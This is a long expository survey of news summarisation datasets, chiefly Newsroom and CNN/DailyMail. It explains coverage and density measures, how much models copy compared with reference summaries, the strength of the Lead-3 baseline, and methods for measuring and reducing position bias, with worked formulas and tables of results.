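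Neither label fits all of Newsroom. The description of Anton Hammerl's death in Libya says who he was and where and when he died, which is enough for someone who reads no further. The invitation to read the *Washington Post* summarises nothing. A useful test is whether someone who reads only the description learns the main news, but the pipeline has no step that checks this. Counting the words that a description shares with its article can't replace such a check. BuzzFeed's descriptions, for example, often use words that are not in the article, which can mean that the writer has restated the story well or that the description is a joke or a tease. Many of Newsroom's descriptions are good summaries, but the claim of an "explicit purpose" is too strong for the whole collection.

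### Why CNN/DailyMail stayed ahead

Newsroom did not replace CNN/DailyMail, although it has more than four times as many pairs and nineteen times as many publishers. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) lists both and calls CNN/DailyMail the most widely used summarisation dataset. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) audited three collections, chosen partly for their popularity, which included CNN/DailyMail and XSum but not Newsroom.

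Newsroom was probably used less than CNN/DailyMail mainly because it came later. Grusky and colleagues presented it at a conference in June 2018, when CNN/DailyMail was already the standard test. Of the 18 summarisation models from 2018 that Shi and colleagues list, 13 used CNN/DailyMail and none used Newsroom. A team with a new model needs earlier scores to compare it with, so each new set of CNN/DailyMail scores gave the next team another reason to use that dataset.

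Newsroom is also harder to obtain and takes more computing to train on. CNN/DailyMail downloads automatically, while Newsroom requires registration or a long crawl. Shi and colleagues trained their networks for 35 passes through CNN/DailyMail and only 20 through Newsroom, but the Newsroom training still involved about twice as many examples, which was a significant burden for a university group in 2018.

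Greater legal caution did not make Newsroom more popular. Dahan and Stanovsky note that other researchers consider CNN/DailyMail and XSum "legally questionable", but both datasets remained popular and easy to download.

Researchers have used Newsroom for things CNN/DailyMail lacks. *Searching for Effective Neural Extractive Summarization* treats its seven largest publishers as separate domains, to test how well a model trained on one publisher's articles summarises another's. Other researchers have used the 420 system summaries that crowd workers rated for the original Newsroom paper. *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning* (2020) tested a new metric on those ratings and trained it on 108,802 other Newsroom pairs. This is exactly the size of the released test set minus the 60 articles whose summaries were rated, so the training data were very probably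 the rest of the test set.

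## Copying from the article: coverage, density and novel words

To show how differently Newsroom's 38 publishers write summaries, Grusky and colleagues measured how much of each summary was copied from its article. They also recorded the length of each copied run of words, because a count of shared words alone would not distinguish a copied name from a copied paragraph. Later researchers have used the resulting measures, coverage and density, to describe other datasets and the output of models.

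### Finding the copied fragments

The procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it searches the article for the longest run of words that matches the summary from that point on. If it finds one, it records the run as a copied fragment and continues from the word after it. If the word doesn't occur in the article, the procedure marks it as new and moves to the next word.

Take an invented article of 20 words: "The council met on Monday. The council voted to close the library in May. Staff will move to other branches." The 12-word summary is "The council voted to shut the library and move staff in May". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the procedure takes these steps:

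| Summary word reached | Longest match in the article | Length |
|---|---|---|
| the | the council voted to | 4 |
| shut | none | new word |
| the | the library | 2 |
| and | none | new word |
| move | move | 1 |
| staff | staff | 1 |
| in | in May | 2 |

The article contains "the" three times. The match starting at the first stops after "the council", but the match starting at the second runs to four words, so the procedure keeps the longer one. "Move" and "staff" both occur in the article, but "staff" never directly follows "move", so each is a separate fragment.

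Let $F$ be the set of fragments, $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the number of words in the summary and the article. The three measures are

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \text{Density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2,\qquad \text{Compression ratio}=\frac{|A|}{|S|}$$

For the library summary, coverage is 10/12, or 0.83, density is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/12, or 2.17, and the compression ratio is 20/12, or 1.67.

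The square in the density formula comes from averaging over words. Each word of a four-word fragment counts as 4, so the fragment adds 4 × 4 to the sum, while a new word adds nothing. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a 10-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. Density is higher when a summary copies whole clauses than when it only shares the article's vocabulary. If the seven copied words formed a single fragment, density would rise to 49/10, or 4.9, and if they were scattered one by one, it would fall to 0.7. Coverage would be 0.7 either way.

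Coverage overstates deliberate copying because it includes words such as "the" and "of", which almost any summary would use. Any summary word that also occurs in the article counts as a fragment of at least one word, so coverage is 1 minus the share of new words. Density cannot exceed the number of words in the summary. A fully copied summary of 50 words can reach 50, but one of 25 words can reach only 25, so it is risky to compare densities across datasets with summaries of different lengths.

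### How the datasets and publishers differ

Grusky and colleagues plotted coverage against density for most of Newsroom's publishers and for three older collections. CNN/DailyMail had higher coverage and density than any other dataset or publisher. Summaries in the New York Times corpus also tended to copy from the article. The DUC summaries resembled those of Newsroom's tersest publishers and had a much higher median compression ratio than any other dataset or publisher.

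Each publisher in Newsroom has its own pattern of copying. BuzzFeed's descriptions rarely contain long copied fragments, and their coverage varies widely. Publishers whose descriptions are long relative to their articles copy to many different degrees. Those with very short descriptions are more uniform, partly because a ten-word description can't contain a twenty-word fragment.

Another common measure is the share of a summary's words, or pairs of neighbouring words, that do not occur in the article. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, tabulated both for four sets of reference summaries:

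| Reference summaries | Novel words | Novel word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Daily Mail | 17.0% | 53.8% |
| Newsroom | 18.9% | 47.5% |
| XSum | 35.7% | 82.4% |

The library summary is typical of CNN: 2 of its 12 words and 6 of its 11 word pairs are new. The New York Times corpus has more new words, 22.6% according to Narayan and colleagues, and 55.6% new pairs. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) supports the figures for CNN/DailyMail and XSum with a small check, which found 17% new content in 50 CNN/DailyMail references and 39% in 50 from XSum.

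Newsroom's creators presented it as an alternative to heavily copied summaries, yet a smaller share of its summaries' word pairs are new, meaning absent from the article, than in CNN or the Daily Mail. The gap is wider for three-word sequences. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, found that 58.1% of these were new in Newsroom, against 72.4% for CNN and 72.1% for the Daily Mail.

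An average does not measure spread, however. Suppose a third of a dataset's summaries had 5% new pairs, a third 50% and a third 88%. The average would be 48%, close to Newsroom's, but the summaries would range from near-complete copies to near-complete rewrites. CNN and Daily Mail bullet points are more uniform in style, taking most of their words from the article but recombining them in short pieces. Newsroom has more full copies and more full rewrites. The full copies probably explain why Newsroom's average share of new pairs is low, even though CNN/DailyMail looks more extractive in the plots, which show where most summaries lie.

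Newsroom is therefore more varied than CNN/DailyMail, but not more abstractive on average. Training a model on all of Newsroom probably won't make it reword more than training it on CNN/DailyMail would.

### Scores on three parts of Newsroom

Grusky and colleagues sorted Newsroom's pairs by density and cut them into extractive, mixed and abstractive subsets, each with about 330,000 training pairs. They then scored the same systems on each part of the validation set. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2:

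| System | Extractive | Mixed | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 53.05 / 49.01 | 25.15 / 12.88 | 13.69 / 2.42 |
| Pointer-N | 39.11 / 27.95 | 25.48 / 11.04 | 14.66 / 2.26 |
| Network that cannot copy | 6.08 / 0.21 | 5.67 / 0.15 | 6.21 / 1.07 |
| Fragments | 98.95 / 97.89 | 92.68 / 82.09 | 73.43 / 47.66 |

Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article whichever subset it is tested on, and its summaries may be equally useful to a reader each time. But its ROUGE-1 is three-quarters lower on the abstractive subset than on the extractive one, and its ROUGE-2 is one-twentieth as high. Pointer-N, the copying network trained on all of Newsroom, beats Lead-3 by one point of ROUGE-1 on the abstractive subset.

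Reference length also changes between the columns. Narayan and colleagues counted an average of 46 words per reference in the extractive subset, 24 in the mixed subset and 21 in the abstractive one, and Lead-3's three full sentences lose precision against a short reference. Grusky and colleagues also split the validation set by compression ratio, and Lead-3 lost 24 points of ROUGE-1 between the least and most compressed summaries. It lost 32 points when they split by coverage and 39 by density. Length probably accounts for a good part of the fall, but density separates high scores from low ones best.

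The last row, Fragments, is an oracle, a system that sees the reference summary. It runs the procedure on the article and that summary, then joins the copied fragments in order. For the library story it would return "the council voted to the library move staff in May". Grusky and colleagues treat its score as the upper limit for any system that only copies, but human raters placed its broken sentences below the output of most real systems.

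The oracle's score also reveals how much the references copy. All of its words are in the reference, so precision is 1, and recall equals coverage, *c*. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore

$$F1=\frac{2c}{1+c}$$

Reversing this formula gives approximate coverage of 0.98 for the extractive subset, 0.86 for the mixed one and 0.58 for the abstractive one. Even in the abstractive subset, more than half the words in the descriptions also appear in the article, though many of them are common words such as "the". For CNN/DailyMail, where Fragments scored 93.36, the same calculation gives 0.88.

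On the extractive subset, a system could reproduce almost the whole reference by copying, yet Pointer-N scored only 39. The difficulty there is choosing which words to copy, and a better writing style would not help with that.

Whole sentences match the summaries much less closely than fragments do. In the XSum paper, Narayan and colleagues scored a different oracle, which picks the set of complete article sentences with the highest ROUGE. Its ROUGE-1 was 50.4 on CNN and 55.1 on the Daily Mail, far below the Fragments score on the two combined. The people who wrote the bullet points took most of their words from the article but cut and rearranged its sentences.

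### Why trained models copy more than the references do

Copying helps a model both in training and in scoring. A fine-tuned model learns by predicting each word of a reference summary from the words before it. If the next word is often the next word of an article sentence, continuing that sentence is a safe prediction, so the model learns to do it. Narayan and colleagues (2019) say that systems trained on CNN/DailyMail or the New York Times corpus inevitably learn mostly to copy, even when their design allows them to reword.

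ROUGE then gives credit for the same copied words. One CNN reference reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". See and colleagues point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of the same story but would score zero. They argue that the bullet points depart from the article's wording so unpredictably that a model scores better on average by copying the article.

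Later measurements support this argument. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, found that half of the words a pointer-generator copied on CNN/DailyMail also occurred in the reference. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, found that fewer than 5% of the new words in summaries by Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 with no special training on the dataset, matched new words in the reference. The two studies used different models, and many of the copied matches must be very common words. Still, a word copied from the article is clearly more likely to gain credit under ROUGE than a new word that replaces it. *Point-less* (2019) describes a training method for pointer-generators that produced many more new word sequences and slightly lower ROUGE scores.

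ROUGE's strictness about wording partly explains why copying systems did so well, but Lead-3 must also have had an advantage in content. See and colleagues also scored their models with METEOR, which can count synonyms and different word endings as matches. When these counted, their best model gained 1.4 points, but Lead-3 gained 1.7 and stayed ahead, at 22.2 to 18.7.

Models trained on these references copied much longer runs than the references did. See and colleagues' best model copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article, while only 1.3% of reference sentences were full copies. *StructSum* (2020) reports 51.7% for the same design and 21.7% for a new model that represents the document's structure. Gehrmann and colleagues found that more than half of the copied words in their pointer-generator's output belonged to runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in the references.

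During training, the average weight the network put on generating a word instead of copying one rose from 0.30 to 0.53. When the trained network wrote its own summaries, the weight dropped to 0.17, so it mostly copied. See and colleagues think this is probably because the network is given the reference summary word by word in training, and the reference often departs from the article's sentences. At test time the network is given its own previous words instead, and after copying five words from a sentence it can easily guess the sixth.

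Gehrmann and colleagues tried to break up the long copied runs by training a separate classifier to mark the article words that belong in a summary, and letting the pointer-generator copy only those. Very long runs became rarer and ROUGE-1 rose from 39.1 to 41.2, but the share of new words fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, compared with 14.8% in the references. The model had learned to trim sentences with hardly any rewording. Coverage went up while the longest fragments became less common, so a single figure for "abstractiveness" would not show both changes.

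Goyal and colleagues ran two versions of BRIO, then one of the best fine-tuned models, on news from 2022. The version trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote 12.1% new words when summarising CNN articles, and the version trained on XSum wrote 24.6% when summarising BBC articles. The articles differ too, but GPT-3, which they prompted without fine-tuning it on either dataset, wrote about 16% new words for both. Most of the difference between the BRIO versions therefore seems to come from the reference summaries they were trained on.

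### How much newer models copy

Large language models copy shorter runs than the fine-tuned models did. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, collected summaries of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles from nine models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured them alongside summaries by hired writers:

| Summaries | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 0.81 | 2.07 |
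| Nine large language models, average | 0.83 | 2.70 |
| Small models trained on the nine models' summaries | 0.93–0.97 | 5.97–16.34 |

The large models use the article's vocabulary about as much as the writers do, but copy it in slightly longer runs. The small models in the last row learned from summaries with an average density of 2.70, but their own summaries had at least twice that density. The pointer-generator also copied more than its references did in 2017. When Wang and colleagues trained the small models on summaries from a single-model collection, average density was 14.5, compared with 9.3. They suggest that training on several phrasings of the same content makes a small model less dependent on the article's wording.

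*Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific abstracts written by people and by 2025 models, including Llama 4, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The human writers used more new word sequences than any of the models, and Llama 4 and gpt-oss came closest to them. An abstract is already a summary, with less to cut and more technical terms to keep than a news story, so the size of that gap may not carry over to news. In both studies, though, people reworded somewhat more than models did.

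Iyer and Caragea's experiment shows how easily more copying still raises ROUGE. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and their method, BLooP, adds a fixed bonus to any word that would complete a word pair from the article. It involves no training. On the CNN/DailyMail test set, it raised ROUGE-2 for all three models they tried:

| Model | ROUGE-1 before and after | ROUGE-2 before and after |
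|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 → 40.4 | 17.0 → 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 36.8 → 38.0 | 13.5 → 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.3 → 35.0 | 13.1 → 15.1 |

Gemma's summaries matched more of the reference's word pairs but not more of its individual words, as its ROUGE-1 fell slightly. A gain of two ROUGE-2 points would once have been enough to justify a paper on a new model.

### When copying is right

BLooP may also have made the summaries more faithful. Human judges compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without it. They found the BLooP version, which copied more, more faithful for nine articles (18%) and less faithful for four (8%), and saw no difference for the rest. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. The judges noticed no loss of readability.

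It is reasonable to expect such a result in news, because a summary should not reword a quotation, name, date or score, and a synonym for a legal charge may be false. See and colleagues' baseline, which could not copy, produced "destabilize" where a story about Nigeria had "thwart", introducing a false threat to the country's economy. Counting new words does not distinguish such a mistake from rewording. The baseline produced more new word sequences than the copying network, but See and colleagues warn that many of them were errors.

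*Multi-LexSum* (2022), a dataset of summaries of American civil rights lawsuits, treats high coverage as a sign of accuracy, because a summary with few new words is less likely to contain unsupported names and facts. Its long summaries have a coverage of 0.94, but their copied fragments are short, with a density between 2 and 4. XSum's reference summaries have a coverage of 0.67 and a density of 1.10. This reasoning is plausible for a whole dataset but unreliable for a single summary. For example, the false report that the teacher Brady Olson had opened fire consisted entirely of words from the article.

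The case for copying is strongest for short fragments, such as names and figures. It doesn't justify taking a third of all sentences whole, because a whole sentence includes its less important clauses. But no density threshold separates good copying from bad. In an example from See and colleagues, an article on Andy Murray's match at the Miami Open says that Dominic Thiem pushed Murray hard before "going down". The model's summary replaces this roundabout wording with one new word, "defeated", and copies both names, the score and the length of the match from the article. The summary's coverage is 0.93 and its density is 6.4, three times the hired writers' average, yet an editor would want to reword little of it.

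## The advantage of the first sentences

A system that copies from an article has to decide which parts to copy, and in news the opening is usually a good choice. Journalists put the most newsworthy facts in the first paragraphs, followed by details and then background, an order they call the inverted pyramid. A reader who stops after three sentences has normally learned the main news, so Lead-3, the baseline that returns the first three sentences, can produce a respectable summary without analysing the article.

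Lead-3 can also fail badly. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) includes one example where it works and one where it fails. The first is a CNN/DailyMail article that opens with Bangladesh's 79-run win over Pakistan at cricket, the two batsmen who scored centuries and the date of the next match. Its reference summary gives the same facts in almost the same words. The second is about an Indiana pizzeria that shut after an online threat over its owners' statement that they would not cater a same-sex wedding. Its opening sentences include "What does it cost you? What do you gain?", and Lead-3's summary contains no news.

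### Lead-3 against trained systems

Grusky and colleagues, who spell the name Lede-3, introduced the baseline as a lower bound for their other systems. On both datasets it beat all of them. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

| System | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom (released test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 38.64 / 17.12 / 35.13 | 30.49 / 21.27 / 28.42 |
| Pointer-C, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 32.51 / 11.90 / 28.95 | 20.25 / 7.32 / 17.30 |
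| Pointer-S, trained on part of Newsroom | 34.33 / 13.79 / 28.42 | 24.50 / 12.60 / 20.33 |
| Pointer-N, trained on all of Newsroom | 31.61 / 11.70 / 27.23 | 26.02 / 13.25 / 22.43 |
| TextRank | 29.06 / 11.14 / 24.57 | 22.77 / 9.79 / 18.98 |

TextRank is an older extractive program that ranks an article's sentences much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages. It does not take the inverted pyramid into account, and it scores about eight ROUGE-1 points below Lead-3 on Newsroom and nearly ten below on CNN/DailyMail.

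Lead-3's ROUGE-1 is eight points lower on Newsroom than on CNN/DailyMail, but its ROUGE-2 is four points higher. Newsroom's references are about half as long, so three full sentences include many words that don't match. But some Newsroom descriptions repeat the article's opening almost word for word, which gives very high ROUGE-2 scores. Publishers' software probably produced some of these descriptions by copying the first sentence, so Lead-3's strength on Newsroom comes from web publishing as well as from how journalists order facts.

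See and colleagues had reported a narrower gap on CNN/DailyMail a year earlier. Their best pointer-generator scored 39.53, 17.28 and 36.38, against 40.34, 17.70 and 36.57 for Lead-3. They point out that an average article has 39 sentences, which leaves many equally valid ways to choose three or four highlights. Some references are complete summaries, while others pick out a few interesting details. Choosing the opening sentences is the safest guess for a system that cannot predict which details the editor picked.

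Lead-3 has nothing to train and no random element, so two teams with the same text and scoring program should get identical results. Published scores on the CNN/DailyMail test set nevertheless differ. Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, and two other teams came close to See and colleagues' figures, while Grusky and colleagues' are clearly lower:

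| Lead-3 as reported by | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Xing and colleagues | 40.30 | 17.52 | 36.54 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | 40.24 | 17.53 | 36.49 |
| Grenander and colleagues | 40.06 | 17.53 | 36.18 |
| Grusky and colleagues | 38.64 | 17.12 | 35.13 |

The differences must come from how each team prepared the text or ran ROUGE. Programs split sentences in different places, especially around photo captions and the place names that open many reports, and this changes the text that Lead-3 returns. Both teams used Lin's original ROUGE program, but Grusky and colleagues ran it with its default settings, while See and colleagues ran it through a package called pyrouge, possibly with different settings. Neither paper mentions stemming, which tends to affect single-word matches more than word-pair matches. A difference in stemming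 would therefore fit the gap between the two papers, which is 1.7 points for ROUGE-1 but only 0.6 for ROUGE-2.

The choice of Lead-3 baseline can reverse a conclusion. See and colleagues' model scores 39.53, which is below the Lead-3 score they report but almost a point above the one Grusky and colleagues report.

### Where the important content lies

Lead-3's scores show that an article's opening resembles the reference summaries, but they don't show how much important content comes later. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to read 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and select the most important sentences. Nearly 60% of the selections came from the first third of the article, about 25% from the second and about 15% from the last. This pattern fits the inverted pyramid, but a summary limited to the first third would still miss about 40% of what these readers selected.

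Grenander and colleagues traced the reference summaries to article sentences by finding the three sentences in each article that together gave the highest ROUGE against the reference. Only 27% of these best sentences were among the article's first three. An even spread through a 39-sentence article would put about 8% there, so the lead has a large advantage over any other part, but on average it contains fewer than one of the three best sentences. Selecting the best three sentences instead of the first three (Lead-3) would raise ROUGE-1 from 40.1 to 56.5. They also cite earlier findings that more than 20–30% of the sentences worth including come from the second half of the article.

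Facts from the opening often return later in the story. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, measured what share of a reference's words, excluding common ones such as "the", also occur in its article. The median for CNN/DailyMail was 84%, and it fell only to 78% when they removed the article's first three sentences. Much of this overlap must be names, which recur throughout a story. Still, a reference sentence that resembles the lead may not have come from it, and a model could often find the same material further down.

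### What models learn from news

A model trained on these articles can do well using only the position of each sentence. Xing and colleagues trained an extractive model on sentence positions alone. Its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail was 40.13, compared with 41.02 for the same design with the words included. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, cite a similar result by Zhong and colleagues, 40.08 against 41.31. In both cases, including the words added only about a point.

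Models that use the words of an article still favour its opening. Grenander and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Kedzie and colleagues that extractive news models took up to 58% of their selected sentences from the lead. Grenander and colleagues measured 68% and 70% for two newer systems trained to maximise ROUGE directly, RNES and BanditSum. In the best possible selection, 27% of the sentences come from the lead.

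To find out how much BanditSum depended on position, they changed the order of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. They trained one copy of the model on each version and tested each copy on all of them. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on the validation set:

| Training articles | Tested on original order | Tested on shuffled order | Tested on reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
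| Original order | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 |
| Shuffled order | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 |
| Reversed order | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 |
| None (Lead-3) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 |

The model trained on normal articles lost 13 points when the sentence order was reversed, although every sentence was still there. Earlier researchers had seen such losses with shuffled articles, but could not rule out that shuffling made the text incoherent. Incoherence does not explain the loss here, because the model trained on reversed articles learned to select sentences from the end and scored 33.59 on the same kind of text, almost as much as the normal model scored on normal articles.

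The model trained on shuffled articles could not learn to use sentence position, and it scored about 30 on every version of the articles. On normal articles it scored three points below the model that could use position and nearly two below Lead-3. Content alone is therefore informative, but in normal news it is a weaker guide than taking the first three sentences.

Models that write their own sentences showed a similar pattern. Kryściński and colleagues collected the outputs of 13 systems from 2017 and 2018, ten of them abstractive, and scored them against both the reference summaries and Lead-3's output. The ROUGE-1 scores were between 39.5 and 41.6 against the references and between 52 and 79 against Lead-3. Part of the gap comes from copying, since text copied from an article matches other text from that article more easily than it matches a reworded reference. But a system that copied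 mainly from the middle would not score so high against the opening.

Some of this dependence was built into the systems. See and colleagues cut each article to its first 400 tokens, roughly half the average length, to save computing time, so their network could not use facts from the second half of a long story. They found that this also gave significantly higher ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail than using the first 800 tokens. Kryściński and colleagues describe such shortcuts as standard practice and list several other systems that used them.

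### Reducing the bias, or using it

Grenander and colleagues tried two ways to make their models rely less on an article's first sentences. One was to train on articles with their sentences shuffled for two passes through the data, and then on normal articles for two more, so that the model learned about content before position. This made almost no difference to BanditSum's scores.

The other method added a penalty to BanditSum's training. By the end of normal training, the model gave nearly every sentence a score of either 0 or 1, and so had stopped considering alternatives to its favourites. The researchers calculated a target share for each sentence from its own ROUGE score. If $r_i$ is the average ROUGE of sentence *i* against the reference, and the article has *n* sentences, the target is

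$$P_R(i)=\frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j}$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these targets and the model's own scores, rescaled to add up to 1:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_R(i)\,\log\frac{P_R(i)}{P_M(i)}$$

Here $P_M(i)$ is the model's share for sentence *i*. The penalty becomes very large if the model gives almost no weight to a sentence that matches the reference, wherever that sentence is. With this penalty, the proportion of sentences selected from the lead fell from 70% to 65%, and ROUGE rose by an average of 0.15 points.

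To see where the gain came from, the team ranked the test articles by how late their best sentences occurred, and took 100 from the start, middle and end of the ranking. The scores are again averages of the three ROUGE measures:

| System | Best sentences early | In between | Best sentences late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 46.17 | 30.90 | 20.18 |
| BanditSum | 43.10 | 32.65 | 21.63 |
| BanditSum with the penalty | 42.63 | 33.05 | 21.96 |
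| Best three sentences | 50.52 | 47.92 | 42.21 |

The penalty lowered scores by half a point on the early articles and raised them by 0.3 to 0.4 on the others. But training with a simpler penalty, which only discouraged overconfident scores and used no ROUGE targets, gave 22.12 on the late articles, so the targets may not have helped there. The larger problem, shown in the last column, is that on articles with important material near the end, every trained system scored only about half of what a good selection would have, and barely more than Lead-3. The late articles were often about British football, and the early ones about British politics.

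Xing and colleagues tried to remove position from the summariser's internal description of each sentence. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict from that description which tenth of the article a sentence came from. They then froze the adversary and trained the summariser to select good sentences while making the adversary's predictions no better than chance. They alternated these two phases and added a new adversary each round, because with only one, the summariser learned to encode position in a different way.

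They trained only on CNN/DailyMail and tested on both that dataset and XSum, whose reference content is spread more evenly through the article. The scores are averages of the three ROUGE measures:

| System | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Lead baseline (three sentences, or one for XSum) | 31.45 | 9.96 |
| Ordinary model | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Position only | 31.29 | 9.91 |
| Words only, without position | 29.24 | 11.42 |
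| Shuffled articles first, then normal ones | 32.27 | 10.47 |
| Adversarial training | 32.18 | 10.61 |
| Best possible selection | 47.14 | 21.16 |

Adversarial training gained 0.29 points on XSum and lost 0.09 on CNN/DailyMail. Leaving out position gained nearly four times as much on XSum but lost three points on CNN/DailyMail. The adversarial method is a reasonable compromise for someone who doesn't know what kind of news the model will receive. None of these methods came close to the best possible selection on either dataset, so lead bias was only one of the models' weaknesses in choosing content.

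Zhu and colleagues used the inverted pyramid as a source of training data. If the first three sentences of a news story are often a summary, then any story can become a training example in which the model reads the rest and writes the missing sentences. The team collected three years of online news through Microsoft's Bing search engine. They dropped articles that repeated an opening sentence word for word, and kept only those in which at least 65% of the opening's less common words also occurred in the rest. The filters removed about 95% of the articles and left 21.4 million.

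They used these to train BART and T5, two general-purpose language models, for one further pass, then tested them without fine-tuning on the target datasets. BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 32.8 to 40.5 on CNN/DailyMail and from 19.3 to 26.2 on XSum. T5 gained about as much on XSum but lost 1.2 points on CNN/DailyMail. BART's new CNN/DailyMail score was only 0.18 above Lead-3, too little to count as a real improvement on copying the opening. The XSum gain is better evidence, because the lead baseline scores only 16.3 there. Human evaluators gave the retrained BART's XSum summaries 4.25 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 before retraining and 3.17 for the first sentence of the article.

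The model was trained to write articles' openings, but it did not learn to copy them because they were never in its input during training. Copying the first sentences of the remaining text seldom matched the target, so the model had to gather facts from the whole article.

### A measure of position bias

These studies count how often a model uses the opening of an article. The references also use it heavily, so the count alone doesn't show whether the model uses it too much. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) therefore compares the model with the references. It defines position bias as drawing on some parts of the article more or less than the references do, so a model that favours the lead as much as the references do is behaving correctly.

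Their procedure cuts each article into *K* segments of nearly equal length. For an article of *N* sentences, let *c* be *N*/*K* rounded down and *d* the remainder. Counting sentences from 0, segment *j* runs from sentence

$$(j-1)c+\min(j-1,d)\quad\text{to}\quad jc+\min(j,d)-1$$

With eight sentences and three segments, *c* and *d* are both 2, and the segments contain sentences 0–2, 3–5 and 6–7. The procedure then matches each summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembles and records the article sentence's segment. The similarity score gives rare shared words more weight than common ones. Over the whole test set, this gives one distribution across segments for the model's summaries and another for the references.

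The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the model's and the references' shares for segment *i*, and neighbouring segments are one unit apart, the distance is

$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{j}(p_i-q_i)\right|$$

Suppose the references draw 60% of their sentences from the first third of the article, 25% from the middle and 15% from the end, like the readers' selections in Kryściński and colleagues' study. Three invented models would score as follows:

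| Source of summaries | First third | Middle third | Last third | Distance from the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

For Model A, the difference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 after one segment and 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 after two. These add up to a distance of 0.30. Model B has the same distance, but it uses the end of the article too much, while Model A uses the start too much. Readers therefore need the shares as well as the distance to see which part a model overuses. Model C treats all parts of the article equally and has the largest bias of the three.

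The measure can miss errors in individual articles because it pools all the articles before comparing. If a model uses the opening of one story when the reference uses the end, and does the reverse for another story, the two errors cancel out. The matching step is also uncertain for news because the same fact may appear near the top and again near the bottom.

Chhabra and colleagues used ten segments to test three older language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Dolly with 7 billion. On CNN/DailyMail, the models favoured the lead as the references did, so all three had little position bias. GPT-3.5 was the most consistent across datasets, while Dolly had a large bias on Reddit posts. On XSum, all three drew mainly on the opening, although the references did not.

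The researchers suggest that models fall back on the opening when they have to reduce a long article to one sentence. XSum's construction may also matter, because each article's opening sentence was removed and used as the reference summary. A model that relies on the inverted pyramid, with the most important information first, might therefore have done better on normal BBC articles.

The team also fine-tuned BART and Pegasus, another summarisation model, on each dataset separately. Position bias was low when the training and test data came from the same dataset and high when they came from different ones, so these models had learned where in an article the content of one publisher's reference summaries comes from and applied that pattern to other texts.

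### Newer models

Later studies have found a mild preference for the beginning. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their sources. Depending on the model and dataset, average similarity was 0.828–0.860 for the beginning, 0.822–0.842 for the middle and 0.820–0.840 for the end. On MediaSum, a collection of news interviews, similarity was at least 5% higher for the beginning than for the middle in only 4.0–6.1% of cases. The comparison does not use reference summaries, so it cannot show whether the preference comes from the models or from sources that put their main points first.

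A related effect appears when a model summarises several articles together. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Order had no significant effect on shared wording or factual consistency. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on similar sets, and found that changing which article came first typically moved ROUGE-1 by less than two points out of 100. The two results are compatible because a summary can lean slightly towards one article and still match a reference equally well. The inverted pyramid cannot explain Ma's result, because the order of the articles was arbitrary.

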